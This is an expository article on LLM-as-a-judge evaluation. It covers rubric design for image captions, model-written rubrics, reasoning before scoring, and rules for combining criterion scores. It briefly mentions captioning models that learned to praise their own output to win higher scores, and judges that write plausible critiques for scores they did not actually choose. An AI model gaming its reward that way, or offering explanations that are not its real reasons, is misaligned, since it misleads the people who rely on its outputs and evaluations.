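Many qualities come in degrees and don't fit a yes/no item. In *Autorubric*, a software framework for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend ordered levels for these qualities and yes/no items where there is a defensible threshold. They advise defining the levels with behavioral anchors, which describe what an output at each level does. For example, an anchor might be "misstates what one of the animals is doing" rather than "fairly accurate".

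They also tried a mixed rubric on 100 synthetic text conversations, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes/no item. On four qualities with ordered levels, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one level. This doesn't prove that yes/no items are better, because factual accuracy was the only one in the rubric and two options are easier to match by chance than five.

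### A short rubric for captions

A first attempt at a caption rubric might have the single criterion "The caption is accurate and detailed". It combines two qualities, so a judge has no clear score for a caption that is accurate but thin. "Detailed" also rewards padding. One repair is to split it into accuracy and coverage, say what each means, and add a third criterion against padding:

| Criterion | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 |
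|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: what the caption says about the image is true | Names a main subject that isn't there, or is mostly false | Names the main subjects correctly but misstates what one of them is doing | Every statement matches the image |
| Coverage: the caption gives the main subjects, their actions and the setting | Leaves out a main subject, or names it only in general terms such as "an animal" | Names every main subject but leaves out an action or the setting | Gives all three, with details that distinguish this image from similar ones |
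| Focus: the caption describes the picture and nothing else | Mostly comments on itself or on things outside the picture | Describes the picture but repeats itself or adds a sentence of comment | Every sentence adds something about the picture |

Scores of 2 and 4 are for captions that fall between two descriptions. The caption with the kitten on its hind legs now gets a 3 for accuracy, whereas it could get a 2 or a 3 under Kumar and colleagues' prompt. A designer who thinks the leap is the most important part of the photo can move misstated actions down to level 2. Either way, the designer decides once and every judge gets the same instruction.

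Extreme captions are good for testing a draft. Suppose level 1 for coverage were defined only as "Leaves out a main subject". The caption "Two animals." would then get a 5 for accuracy, a 3 for coverage and a 5 for focus, an average of 4.3. The kitten caption might get 3, 4 and 5, an average of 4.0, and rank lower. Adding the phrase about general terms to level 1 drops "Two animals." to a 1 for coverage and an average of 3.7. That is still high, but better wording won't fix it, because the remaining problem is the averaging.

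Another useful test is to grade a caption that includes praise of its own quality, like those that Huang and colleagues' captioning models learned to write. The focus criterion is meant to detect such praise.

Designers can also use disagreements to find weak wording. For GIM, Patel and colleagues ran the rubrics under several judge models and rewrote the items on which the judges repeatedly reported low confidence. Chen and colleagues describe researchers who revised a rubric wherever its scores differed from human scores. Even a minimal first draft, once revised this way, matched rubrics written by hand. A criterion on which every sample gets a 5 doesn't help rank the samples, but it may be worth keeping if a failure would be serious, such as a caption that reveals a private address.

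### Rubrics written by models

Because checklists for individual prompts take people so long to write, researchers have had language models write them. The simplest method is to show a model the prompt and ask for criteria. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that this can do more harm than good, and developed a procedure that refines the criteria in several rounds:

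1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes yes/no criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight responses satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. One filter discards any criterion that favors responses by a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over responses by GPT-4o. Another discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
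4. The second and third steps repeat until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. A final calculation adjusts the weights so that criteria that tend to give the same verdict don't count too heavily.

All eight sampled captions of the kitten photo would probably satisfy "Mentions the kitten". The model might split that criterion into "Says that the kitten is in the air" and "Says that the kitten is leaping at the dog's face", which fewer captions would satisfy. In Shen and colleagues' test, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

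The test used text only. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers in which one is correct and the other has a subtle error. The table shows how often each judge preferred the correct answer:

| Rubric | GPT-4o as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Written from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8% | 56.0% |
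| Refined, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| Refined, adjusted weights | 73.3% | 64.8% |

The plain rubrics did worse than chance, possibly because of ties. Under Shen and colleagues' scoring rule, an answer wins only if its total is strictly higher, and two close answers that both satisfy "Explains the reasoning" and "Reaches a conclusion" get the same total.

For GPT-4o, most of the improvement over the plain rubric came from showing the model sample responses, which added 23.9 percentage points. Refinement added another 3.2 points with equal weights or 6.5 with adjusted weights. For Llama, sample responses added 14.5 points, and refinement added another 5.1 with equal weights or 8.8 with adjusted weights.

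The results depended heavily on which model produced the samples. When all of them came from GPT-4o, the refined rubric with equal weights reached only 57.4% with GPT-4o as judge, barely above the result with no rubric. With only Gemini's samples, it reached 66.6%. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to exposure to different styles of reasoning. Another possible explanation is that Gemini solved more of the problems and its correct answers ended up in the criteria. The rubric would still be useful in practice, but part of the gain would come from a better solver rather than better criteria.

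Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Voices, One Reward* that a model asked for criteria as a generic evaluator overlooks things that particular readers care about. Their method, Multi-Role Rubric Generation (MRRG), prompts the same model five times, as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. In each role the model sees the question and a sample response, then writes three to seven yes/no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A program pools the lists and deletes exact duplicates. The judge checks each remaining criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the response satisfies.

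These tests also used text only. The baseline was a rubric that one generic evaluator wrote after seeing a sample response. On JudgeBench, the five roles raised accuracy from 40.9% to 55.1% with the small model Qwen2.5-3B and from 67.8% to 74.8% with GPT-OSS-120B. On PPE, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, accuracy with GPT-OSS-120B rose from 52.8% to 57.8%.

Five roles also produce more criteria than one, so Fu and colleagues ran the generic prompt five times and pooled the results in the same way. With Qwen2.5-3B, this scored 45.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 55.1% for the five roles. The number of criteria therefore explains some of the gain, but the roles seem to explain more. They ran this check only on their smallest model. Their main comparison shows that five roles beat one, but it doesn't include a judge without a rubric, so it doesn't show whether either is better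 than using no rubric.

Both procedures could write criteria for images, and Yu and colleagues use a similar one for visual questions, in which several models propose criteria independently and another step merges them into one checklist. A criterion can also call for an exact check by a program, such as comparing a number or a position in the image with a known value. The program may check only a value that the response states. The rules exclude a criterion such as whether the response correctly describes both a man's red hat and his position beside a bicycle, because a model would first have to judge the whole description true or false, and the program would only check that verdict.

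### What a rubric leaves out

Multi-Crit's prompt instructs the judge to grade on one criterion and consider nothing else. The Modality Maturity Index gives its judge a similar instruction. This helps keep the grades separate, but it also lets the judge ignore any fault that no criterion covers. A caption that described a person accurately but insultingly could get a 5 on all three criteria of the caption rubric above.

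Fu and colleagues call such gaps dimensional blind spots. Their example is a request to list and analyze the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The generic evaluator's rubric followed the request literally, with criteria such as listing all the companies and describing each one's strategy. They show a passing answer that gives a brief overview company by company, starting with Apple and Amazon. The five-role rubric instead rewards an answer for stating that the task is impractical, setting a narrower scope and avoiding claims that nobody can verify.

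The wider rubric is also flawed, because two of its criteria are nearly the same. One is for acknowledging that covering every company is impractical, and the other is for acknowledging that the request is too broad. The program keeps both because their wording differs. Together they carry 6 of the 25 weight points among the nine criteria printed in the paper. Fu and colleagues keep near-duplicates on purpose, because agreement between roles can signal that something matters. However, it can also just mean that one model produced the same criterion twice.

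Good rules for wording can also create gaps. Patel and colleagues examined outputs that the judge for the Modality Maturity Index had accepted but people had rejected, and found that most were edits of a user's image or video that strayed from the original. The judge had the original, but the rules forbid any item that depends on comparing the output with the input, so an item can require "a map seen from directly above" but not "the same map". For the same reason, no item can check whether the sound matches the video.

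Long checklists can also make omissions harder to notice. Chen and colleagues report a study of tasks that require complete answers. Judges that gave one overall verdict using a detailed rubric did better than judges that checked items one by one. A judge that sees one item at a time is not prompted to look for what is missing from the whole answer.

The designer could add a final criterion for serious faults that the others don't cover. A criterion this vague would go against the GIM guidelines, and judges would probably disagree about it more than about the rest. It may work better as a prompt for human review than as part of the score. When the judge reports such a fault, a person reads the output and, if the judge is right, writes a specific criterion for it.

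## Asking the judge to reason before it scores

A prompt can ask the judge to give only a score, to write a sentence or two first, or to write a full analysis of the image and the output first. Asking for the analysis first is called chain-of-thought prompting. Many judge prompts include it, but test results are mixed on whether it improves the scores. It often makes scores worse when a small judge scores one output at a time.

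### The prompt, step by step

A reasoning prompt for the caption rubric above could give the judge four steps:

1. Describe the image, for example "A kitten is in midair, leaping at a dog's face."
2. List the evidence for each criterion. For accuracy, the caption says that the kitten stands on its hind legs, which contradicts the description.
3. Compare the evidence with the level descriptions. Level 3 for accuracy fits, because the caption names both animals correctly but misstates what one is doing.
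4. Print each score in a fixed format, such as "Accuracy: 3" on its own line, so that a program can find it.

The order matters because a language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the words before it. The score can therefore depend on the judge's written description and evidence only if the judge writes them first.

Real prompts often spell out only some of these steps. Kumar and colleagues adapted their general prompt for visual tasks from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. It tells the judge to examine the image attentively, analyze it comprehensively, use that analysis to critique the response, and then form a judgment. It then describes five score levels. A 1 is for a response that strays far from the user's instruction, a 3 for one that addresses it adequately but may lack sophistication, and a 5 for one that follows it perfectly and excels in every quality. The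 prompt then tells the judge not to let length influence the grade and gives the user's instruction and the response. Like their caption prompt, it ends with a written analysis and then a score line.

This covers the first and last steps well. But the prompt doesn't require evidence on each quality or a comparison with the level descriptions, so the judge can go straight from a general impression to a score.

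*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) requires the judge to fill in labeled sections when it compares two responses. The judge describes the images in the prompt and in each response, lists the checkable claims in each response, checks those claims against its descriptions, compares the responses on every criterion, and gives each response a different score from 1 to 10. The judging prompt in *Multi-Crit* (2025) is less strict, but it asks the judge to refer to specific elements of the responses and relevant visual details.

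For questions with a right answer, *PhyCritic* (2026) has the judge work out its own answer first, then use it as a reference when grading the responses. This should help with chart questions, where the obvious way to check an answer is to read the value off the chart. However, a judge that misreads the chart will probably mark a correct answer wrong.

### G-Eval and steps written in advance

In *G-Eval* (2023), an influential early version of the method, Liu, Iter and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade text. The developer describes the task and a criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary. The model turns these into evaluation steps, such as finding the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order. A second prompt combines the criterion, the steps and the text to be graded, and ends with a form for the score. These scores agreed with human judgments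 better than scores from ROUGE or from BERTScore, which compares texts using a model's representations of their words.

G-Eval's steps describe how to grade coherence in general, so the same list works for every summary. Kumar and colleagues instead ask the judge for a new analysis of each response. Most of the tests below examine this response-by-response analysis, and poor results in those tests aren't evidence against preparing the steps in advance.

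### What the writing could add, and how it could do harm

Asking the judge to describe the image should make it examine the image before it decides on a score. Kumar, Feng and Tang argue that a description is especially useful at the start of the response, because a model's attention to the image declines as its text gets longer. They cite a study in which models invented objects in long captions but correctly denied that the objects were there when asked directly. If attention does decline this way, the judge should consider the image before it discusses the caption at length.

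Written reasoning also gives a person something to check. If the judge writes that the kitten is standing, anyone with the photo can see the mistake and distrust the accuracy score.

But the explanation may not be the real reason for the score. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a template for producing training data, in which a model is given an edited image and a score from 1 to 4 and must write a critique justifying the score. For a 3, the critique should name a specific minor flaw, such as slight noise in a shadow. A model can therefore write a detailed and plausible critique for a score it didn't choose. A person who confirms that the shadow is noisy still can't tell whether the noise is why the image got a 3.

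The description can also be wrong. Suppose the judge misreads the photo and writes that the kitten is standing on its hind legs. The false caption then matches the description and gets a 5 for accuracy, while a caption that correctly says the kitten is leaping loses points. This mistake is more likely because the caption is already in the prompt when the judge writes its description. A developer could ask for the description in an extra call that includes only the image.

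An experiment by Kumar, Feng and Tang shows how much the description matters. They gave an untrained judge the right image, an image from another example, or a blank gray square, and tested whether its preference reversed correctly when they swapped the two responses. It did so most often with the right image and least often with the wrong one. They explain that a judge with the wrong image describes it accurately, and the description then conflicts with the responses. With a blank square, the judge makes up a description that sometimes happens to fit. Accuracy was close to chance with both the wrong image and the blank square, so neither could replace the right image.

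### Committing to one explanation

Even a correct description can lead to different scores. The judge might call the kitten's posture a minor inaccuracy on some runs and a significant one on others. The probability of each score depends on all the explanations that the judge could write:

p(score) = sum over explanations e of p(e) × p(score | e)

Suppose the judge calls the error minor with probability 0.6 and then gives a 3 with probability 0.95 and a 2 with probability 0.05. With probability 0.4 it calls the error significant, and then gives a 2 with probability 0.95 and a 3 with probability 0.05. The overall probability of a 3 is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, so the expected score is 2.59. But if the judge always writes its most likely explanation, it calls the error minor every time, and the expected score is 2.95.

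Suppose that for a better caption the judge would call the error minor with probability 0.9. The expected score over both explanations is 2.86, clearly above the first caption's 2.59. But if the judge writes only the most likely explanation, the expected score is again 2.95, and the two captions tie. The judge's probabilities differed between the captions before it started writing, but the scores no longer reflect that difference. Sampling several explanations for each caption and averaging the scores would recover it, but would take several times as much compute.

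Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this narrowing in text judges by comparing prompts that asked for a brief explanation before a score from 1 to 9 with prompts that asked for the score alone. The judges scored single responses from RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known preference. With an explanation, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from about 0.8 to 0.5.

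### When text judges do better without reasoning

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4o and three small judges (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B) on the four parts of RewardBench and a set of MT-Bench pairs on which human judges were unanimous. The judges worked in three formats: scoring one response at a time, scoring two responses in the same prompt, and picking the better of two without scoring them.

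For the two scoring formats there are 40 comparisons: four judges, two formats and five test sets. Using the probability-weighted score, judges without reasoning were more accurate in 30 of the 40. The table counts how often leaving out the reasoning gave higher accuracy, and adds the picking format:

| Judge | Scoring one response | Scoring two together | Picking the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
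| GPT-4o | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Three small judges | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

Leaving out the reasoning nearly always helped the small judges when they scored a single response, but nearly always hurt them when they picked between two. Without reasoning, Prometheus's accuracy at the second task on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, so Prometheus may have failed to handle the answer format.

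Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two responses is harder for a small model, so the model gains more from reasoning than it loses from the narrower distribution. Scoring both responses in one prompt seems a good compromise because the two scores serve as an intermediate step.

The probability-weighted score was also better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered all three formats with and without reasoning. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *JudgeMoE* that using the whole distribution is usually better than taking a single score.

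Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, had a judge compare two generated images and answer immediately, without any analysis, so that a program could read the probability of each answer. When Qwen3-VL-8B chose the best of eight images, combining the probabilities from both orders of each pair achieved 64.2% of the possible improvement on an automatic preference score, while counting only the judge's votes on the same pairs achieved 56.1%. An extra rule for resolving contradictory preferences may account for some of the difference. Chang and colleagues didn't compare these results with those of a judge that reasons first.

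### When reasoning makes judges more consistent

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results that look quite different. Its test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six text answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and a pair counts as inconsistent if the two verdicts don't agree. On the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability. On the hard set, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so many are close outputs.

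In the main experiment, 13 judges explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. Feng and colleagues then repeated it with a prompt that allowed only the verdict. Without explanations, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set, but only 7 did on the hard set. These are the shares of inconsistent pairs for six of the judges:

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, with explanation | Hard, verdict only |
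|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation on hard items, while the strongest can do without it. The table only partly supports this. Gemini 2.5 Pro held steady without the explanation, but so did Qwen3 4B, one of the smallest judges, and GPT-4o mini improved. The verdict-only prompt also may not have removed all the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, another of the 13 judges, are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer. They may still have done this without showing it in their output.

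### Why the two studies disagree

Model size explains some of the conflict. Wang, Zhang and Choi had judges score single responses from RewardBench. With probability-weighted scores, leaving out the reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 6.6 to 10.6 points for the small judges. But size can't be the whole explanation, because SAGE has small and large judges on both sides of the conflict.

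With the most likely score instead of the one weighted by the score distribution, leaving out the reasoning still won 26 of the 40 comparisons and tied two. But the average gain for single responses on RewardBench fell from 6.5 points to 1.4. A developer who reads only the printed score therefore has less reason to leave out the reasoning.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by calling every pair a tie. Across the 13 judges, those with more inconsistent verdicts also made more errors on questions with known answers, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But this compares different judges, so it doesn't show that a prompt that makes one judge more consistent also makes it more accurate.

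The format seems to matter most, at least for small judges. Reasoning made Wang, Zhang and Choi's small judges more accurate when they picked between two answers, which is the format SAGE used. So the two studies mostly agree on small judges once the format is the same. The effect of reasoning on strong judges is less predictable. GPT-4o usually picked more accurately without it, and it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt the larger judges in SAGE.

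Other tests with text judges fit this reading. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen3 models with and without their built-in thinking mode. Thinking raised accuracy on RewardBench by about 10 percentage points and used less than twice the computation. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters in both modes on choosing between two responses. Thinking helped most in math and coding, where the judge has to check each step. It helped little with safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made the verdicts worse. In some of these failures, the judge's reasoning included considerations irrelevant to the question.

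The type of reasoning also differs between these studies. Qwen's thinking mode comes from training on long problems, while Wang, Zhang and Choi asked ordinary models for a brief explanation. A poor result for brief explanations doesn't show that long reasoning would do equally badly when a judge scores one response.

Another result from SAGE supports preparing the grading method in advance. Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16.1%. They argue that judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next. For example, a judge might reward detail in one comparison and brevity in another.

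### Tests with images

Results from text judges may not carry over to multimodal judges, which also have to interpret the image correctly. Kumar and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained for judging, on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark with and without the analysis step. With the analysis, rank correlation with human grades rose from 0.31 to 0.36, while exact agreement fell from 33.9% to 32.2%. These changes are small, but they suggest that reasoning improved the model's ranking of responses more than its exact scores.

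The analysis also made this judge less certain, whereas it made the text judges more certain. LLaVA-Critic put more than 99% of its probability on a single score for 51.4% of responses without the analysis and 25.6% with it. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning narrowed the score distribution in general-purpose models, so LLaVA-Critic's training as a judge may explain the difference. A developer can't assume that reasoning always narrows the distribution.

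Kumar and colleagues also tried a reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, on short captions. With thinking on, its scores had a correlation of 0.13 with human grades on 924 captions. With thinking off, the correlation was 0.04 on 8,726 captions, and the model gave 72% of them a 4. The two correlations aren't directly comparable because the caption sets differ so much in size. Thinking did not make up for the model's lack of training as a judge. LLaVA-Critic, which has that training and half as many parameters, reached 0.91 on the full set.

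How the judge reasons may matter as well. Kumar, Feng and Tang compared their structured prompt with a plain request to reason about two responses and pick the better one, using the untrained model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. The structured prompt raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. With 500 examples per task, these gains are about 19 and 8 more correct verdicts, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. The structured prompt also listed criteria, which may account for part of the improvement. Both prompts asked for reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether either is better than an immediate answer.

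They then trained the model to use this structure, rewarding it for correct verdicts and for reversing its verdict when the responses swapped places. Its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 58.5% to 77.0%, just above the 76.3% of the much larger Gemini 3 Pro. The gain can't be credited to the reasoning alone, because the training also gave the model practice at the task itself, with about 70,000 examples, mostly of generated and edited images.

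All these image tests, including SAGE and the one by Wang, Zhang and Choi, ended in an overall score or verdict, so they don't show whether reasoning improves separate grades for accuracy, coverage and focus. Reasoning could help by making the judge find evidence for each grade, or it could hurt by carrying one mistaken description into several grades.

### Choosing when to reason

A developer can ask the judge to reason about some outputs and score others immediately. Zhang and colleagues train a small model, called a router, to choose whether the judge should reason first in each comparison, while keeping the average cost within a budget. A simpler rule would be to ask for reasoning on chart and math questions and an immediate score on style.

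Developers need to check either rule on the judge and format they plan to use. A few hundred human-graded outputs are enough to reveal a large difference, like those Wang, Zhang and Choi found with their small judges, but not a gap of one or two points. If the immediate scores are better but people still want explanations, the judge can write them afterwards. Readers should then know that the judge wrote the explanation to fit a score it had already given.

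## Combining criterion scores into one result

A judge that grades a caption on five criteria returns five scores. A developer looking for faults can read them as they are, but a program that picks the best of eight captions has to combine each caption's scores into one result. The usual method is to average them, though other rules can lead to a different winner from the same scores.

### How many results are possible

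Adding up scores on several criteria should produce fewer ties between captions than using a single overall score. One score from 1 to 5 has five possible values, while the sum of five such scores has 21, from 5 to 25. The gain is smaller if the judge uses only part of the scale. A judge that gives only 3, 4 or 5 can produce 11 totals. If it also scores a given caption the same on all five criteria, it can produce only three totals, as many as with a single overall score.

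Captions with different strengths can get the same total score. Suppose a judge grades two captions on Multi-Crit's five criteria, in the order completeness, grounding, factuality, creativity and clarity. The first gets (4, 5, 3, 4, 4) and the second gets (4, 3, 5, 4, 4), so both total 20. The first is rich in visible detail but includes some invented content, while the second is truthful but vague. The separate grades show this difference, but a program can rank the captions only if someone has decided which quality matters more. If factuality counts double, the second caption wins 25 to 23.

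A checklist of ten equally weighted yes/no items has only 11 possible totals, so two responses can easily tie. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) ran two checklist methods on two sets of text response pairs, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The methods gave both responses the same score in 20% to 35% of the pairs.

A program can avoid most of these ties by using the judge's probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of its printed answers. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tested this on groups of text responses, with Mistral-7B as the judge. The correct order depended on how many criteria each response actually satisfied, and a tie between responses that should differ counted as an error. Counting "yes" answers ranked 31% of the groups entirely correctly, while averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities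 ranked 75% entirely correctly.

### What averaging does to noise

Averaging also reduces random error, by an amount that depends on whether the errors on different criteria are related. Suppose each criterion score is the true quality plus an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors on any two criteria have correlation ρ. The sum of K scores then has K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the mean:

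variance of the mean = σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

If the errors in K criterion scores each have variance σ² and are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the average has error variance σ²/K, so averaging five criteria cuts the variance to a fifth. The variance stays at σ² if the errors are identical (ρ = 1).

Now suppose one caption is truly better by 0.4 points on average, σ is 0.5, and the errors follow a normal distribution. The difference between the two captions' means has twice the variance above. This gives the following chances that the better caption scores higher, ignoring the rounding to whole numbers:

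| Score used | Standard deviation of the difference | Better caption scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 0.71 | 71% |
| Mean of five criteria, ρ = 0 | 0.32 | 90% |
| Mean of five criteria, ρ = 0.4 | 0.51 | 78% |
| Mean of five criteria, ρ = 0.8 | 0.65 | 73% |

At a correlation of 0.8, five criteria are barely better than one score, and even an unlimited number of criteria would reach only 74%.

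The same formula, K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), converts K correlated scores into an equivalent number of independent scores. Five criteria with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to panels of judges. Nine text models from seven families classified pairs of sentences, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 for another panel, of ten judges, which is equivalent to 3.5 votes. Errors may well be more correlated when one judge grades all the criteria in one call, because every grade depends on the same reading of the image.

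The fair baseline for five criteria is the average of five overall scores from separate runs. That average also has 21 possible values and, if errors on different runs are independent, puts the better caption first 90% of the time. An experiment that compares five criteria with a single overall score can therefore show an improvement that has nothing to do with the rubric. The rubric may still be cheaper, since a judge can return five grades in one call. Neither method removes a mistake the judge makes every time, such as misreading the kitten's posture.

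Averaging can also hide a difference. Suppose two captions differ by one point in accuracy and are equal on the other four criteria. With σ = 0.5, the better caption gets the higher accuracy score 92% of the time. It gets the higher mean of all five scores only 74% of the time, even with independent errors, because the other four scores add only noise to the comparison.

### Weights

A weighted mean multiplies each score by a weight and divides the sum by the total weight. In Fu and colleagues' checklists, a weight of 3 marks a core need, 2 a significant issue and 1 polish. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) reports that equal weights are more common, but objects that judges grade some criteria much less reliably than others. Tone, for example, is harder to check than whether a response keeps to a length limit. A designer could therefore give tone less weight even if readers care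 about it just as much.

Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. Suppose a judge's accuracy scores average 4 for accurate captions and 2 for inaccurate ones, while its clarity scores average 4 for clear captions and 3.5 for unclear ones. Accuracy then adds 2 points to the total and clarity adds half a point, so accuracy has four times the influence. Fan and colleagues call this difference in average scores the reward gain of a criterion, and a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its gain.

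In tests by Fan and colleagues, limiting how much any one criterion could add to the score difference between two responses worked better than rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain. Rescaling lowered the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75% to 70%, even though it used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. This was partly because rescaling also amplifies noise. Clarity scores that move by only half a point would need to be multiplied by four to match accuracy, which would also multiply their errors by four.

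The choice of weights may not matter much when the criteria are good. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of weighting the criteria on text responses, keeping the criteria and judgments fixed. Some gave each criterion its own weight, and others grouped related criteria first. Accuracy at picking the preferred response ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, and from 71.3% to 73.3% with Llama 3.1 405B.

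Two of the four schemes used Shen and colleagues' adjusted weights, which had added more than 3 percentage points in their own test. Here the weights changed accuracy by −1.0 and +0.3 points when applied across all the items, and by less than 0.1 points when applied within groups. The results probably differ because the weights are designed to correct for overlapping items, which were common in Shen and colleagues' model-written rubrics, while Qian and colleagues used criteria written by experts. The baselines also differed, because Qian and colleagues' simplest scheme already weighted items by importance.

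### Rules that change the winner

In any average, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another, but some rules for combining scores limit this. The example below applies six rules to two captions of the dog and the kitten, graded with the three-criterion caption rubric. Caption A is tidy and covers the whole scene but misstates what both animals are doing. Caption B gets one small detail wrong and buries its description in a long digression about dog breeds.

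| | Accuracy | Coverage | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption A | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Caption B | 4 | 4 | 1 |

| Rule | Caption A | Caption B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mean | 4.0 | 3.0 | A |
| Weighted mean, accuracy counting three times | 3.2 | 3.4 | B |
| Number of criteria scored 4 or more | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| The same count, minus 1 if the caption misstates what a main subject is doing | 1 | 2 | B |
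| Equal mean, but only if accuracy is at least 3 | Rejected | 3.0 | B |
| Lowest score | 2 | 1 | A |

Small changes within a rule can also change the result. Caption A still has the higher weighted mean when accuracy counts double, but B scores higher once the weight on accuracy exceeds 2.5. B is probably the better caption for a blind reader. A wins under the lowest-score rule because a digression counts as much as a false description.

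#### Penalties

A rubric can give negative weights to faults. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework adds the weights of the satisfied items, subtracts the penalties, divides by the total positive weight, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. That limit causes ties among poor outputs, because every output whose penalties exceed its credits gets 0. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) keeps negative totals instead. In its worked example, a response earns 4 on a criterion with weight 10 and 2 on one with weight 5, for a total of 50. A fault with weight −10 and severity 3 subtracts 30, leaving 20.

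#### Required minimums

The strictest form of the minimum rule passes an output only if it satisfies every item, so small errors by the judge add up. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs. If those errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct outputs pass, even though each check looks fine by itself.

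They tested this on text reports about the security of simulated cloud systems. They had planted the flaws in these systems, so they knew which reports were correct. Only 5.6% of the correct reports passed one model-written checklist, mostly because it included requirements that weren't part of the task, such as advice on how to fix a problem. When they kept the judge's answers but let a report pass with one "no", 69.4% of the correct reports passed. However, this also passes any incorrect report that fails only one check.

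Asgari and colleagues also show how to find which checks cause failures. They divide each failure equally among the checks the output failed, so if it failed three, each check gets a one-third share of the failure. The totals over correct outputs show which checks cause false failures, and the totals over flawed outputs show which checks detect real faults. A developer can then rewrite or drop a bad check and keep the strict rule.

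A milder version is a cap, which limits the final score when an output fails an important criterion. For example, a failed safety check might limit the result to 2 out of 5, however high the other scores are. Chen and colleagues have a program apply such rules, because a judge that reads them in its prompt may apply them inconsistently. They compared this method with a plain weighted rule that used the same criterion grades, on four sets of text responses with reference scores from 1 to 5. Exact agreement with the reference scores was 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points higher with their method. On one of the sets, it rose from 40.5% to 43.8%, but agreement within one point fell from 82.4% to 80.8%. The two methods may also have differed in how they converted results to whole scores, so the caps may not account for all of the improvement.

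#### The lowest score

Simple-V2V Bench tests models that create an image from a page of visual instructions, such as a sketch or a color swatch in place of a color's name. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Liu, Cui et al., 2026) uses a multimodal judge to grade each image from 1 to 10 on quality and on alignment, or how well it follows the page. The final score is the lower grade times 10, so an attractive image that ignores the instructions scores low. On style transfer, the paper's own system averaged 7.6 for quality and 2.0 for alignment. Its final score was 20, but averaging the two grades would have given 48.

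In all seven of the benchmark's task types, that system's final score was its alignment grade times 10, apart from rounding. The quality grade was therefore almost never the lower one, and better-looking images would not have raised the score. This scoring method suits a benchmark about following instructions, but it would be a poor training reward for a model that also needs to improve its image quality.

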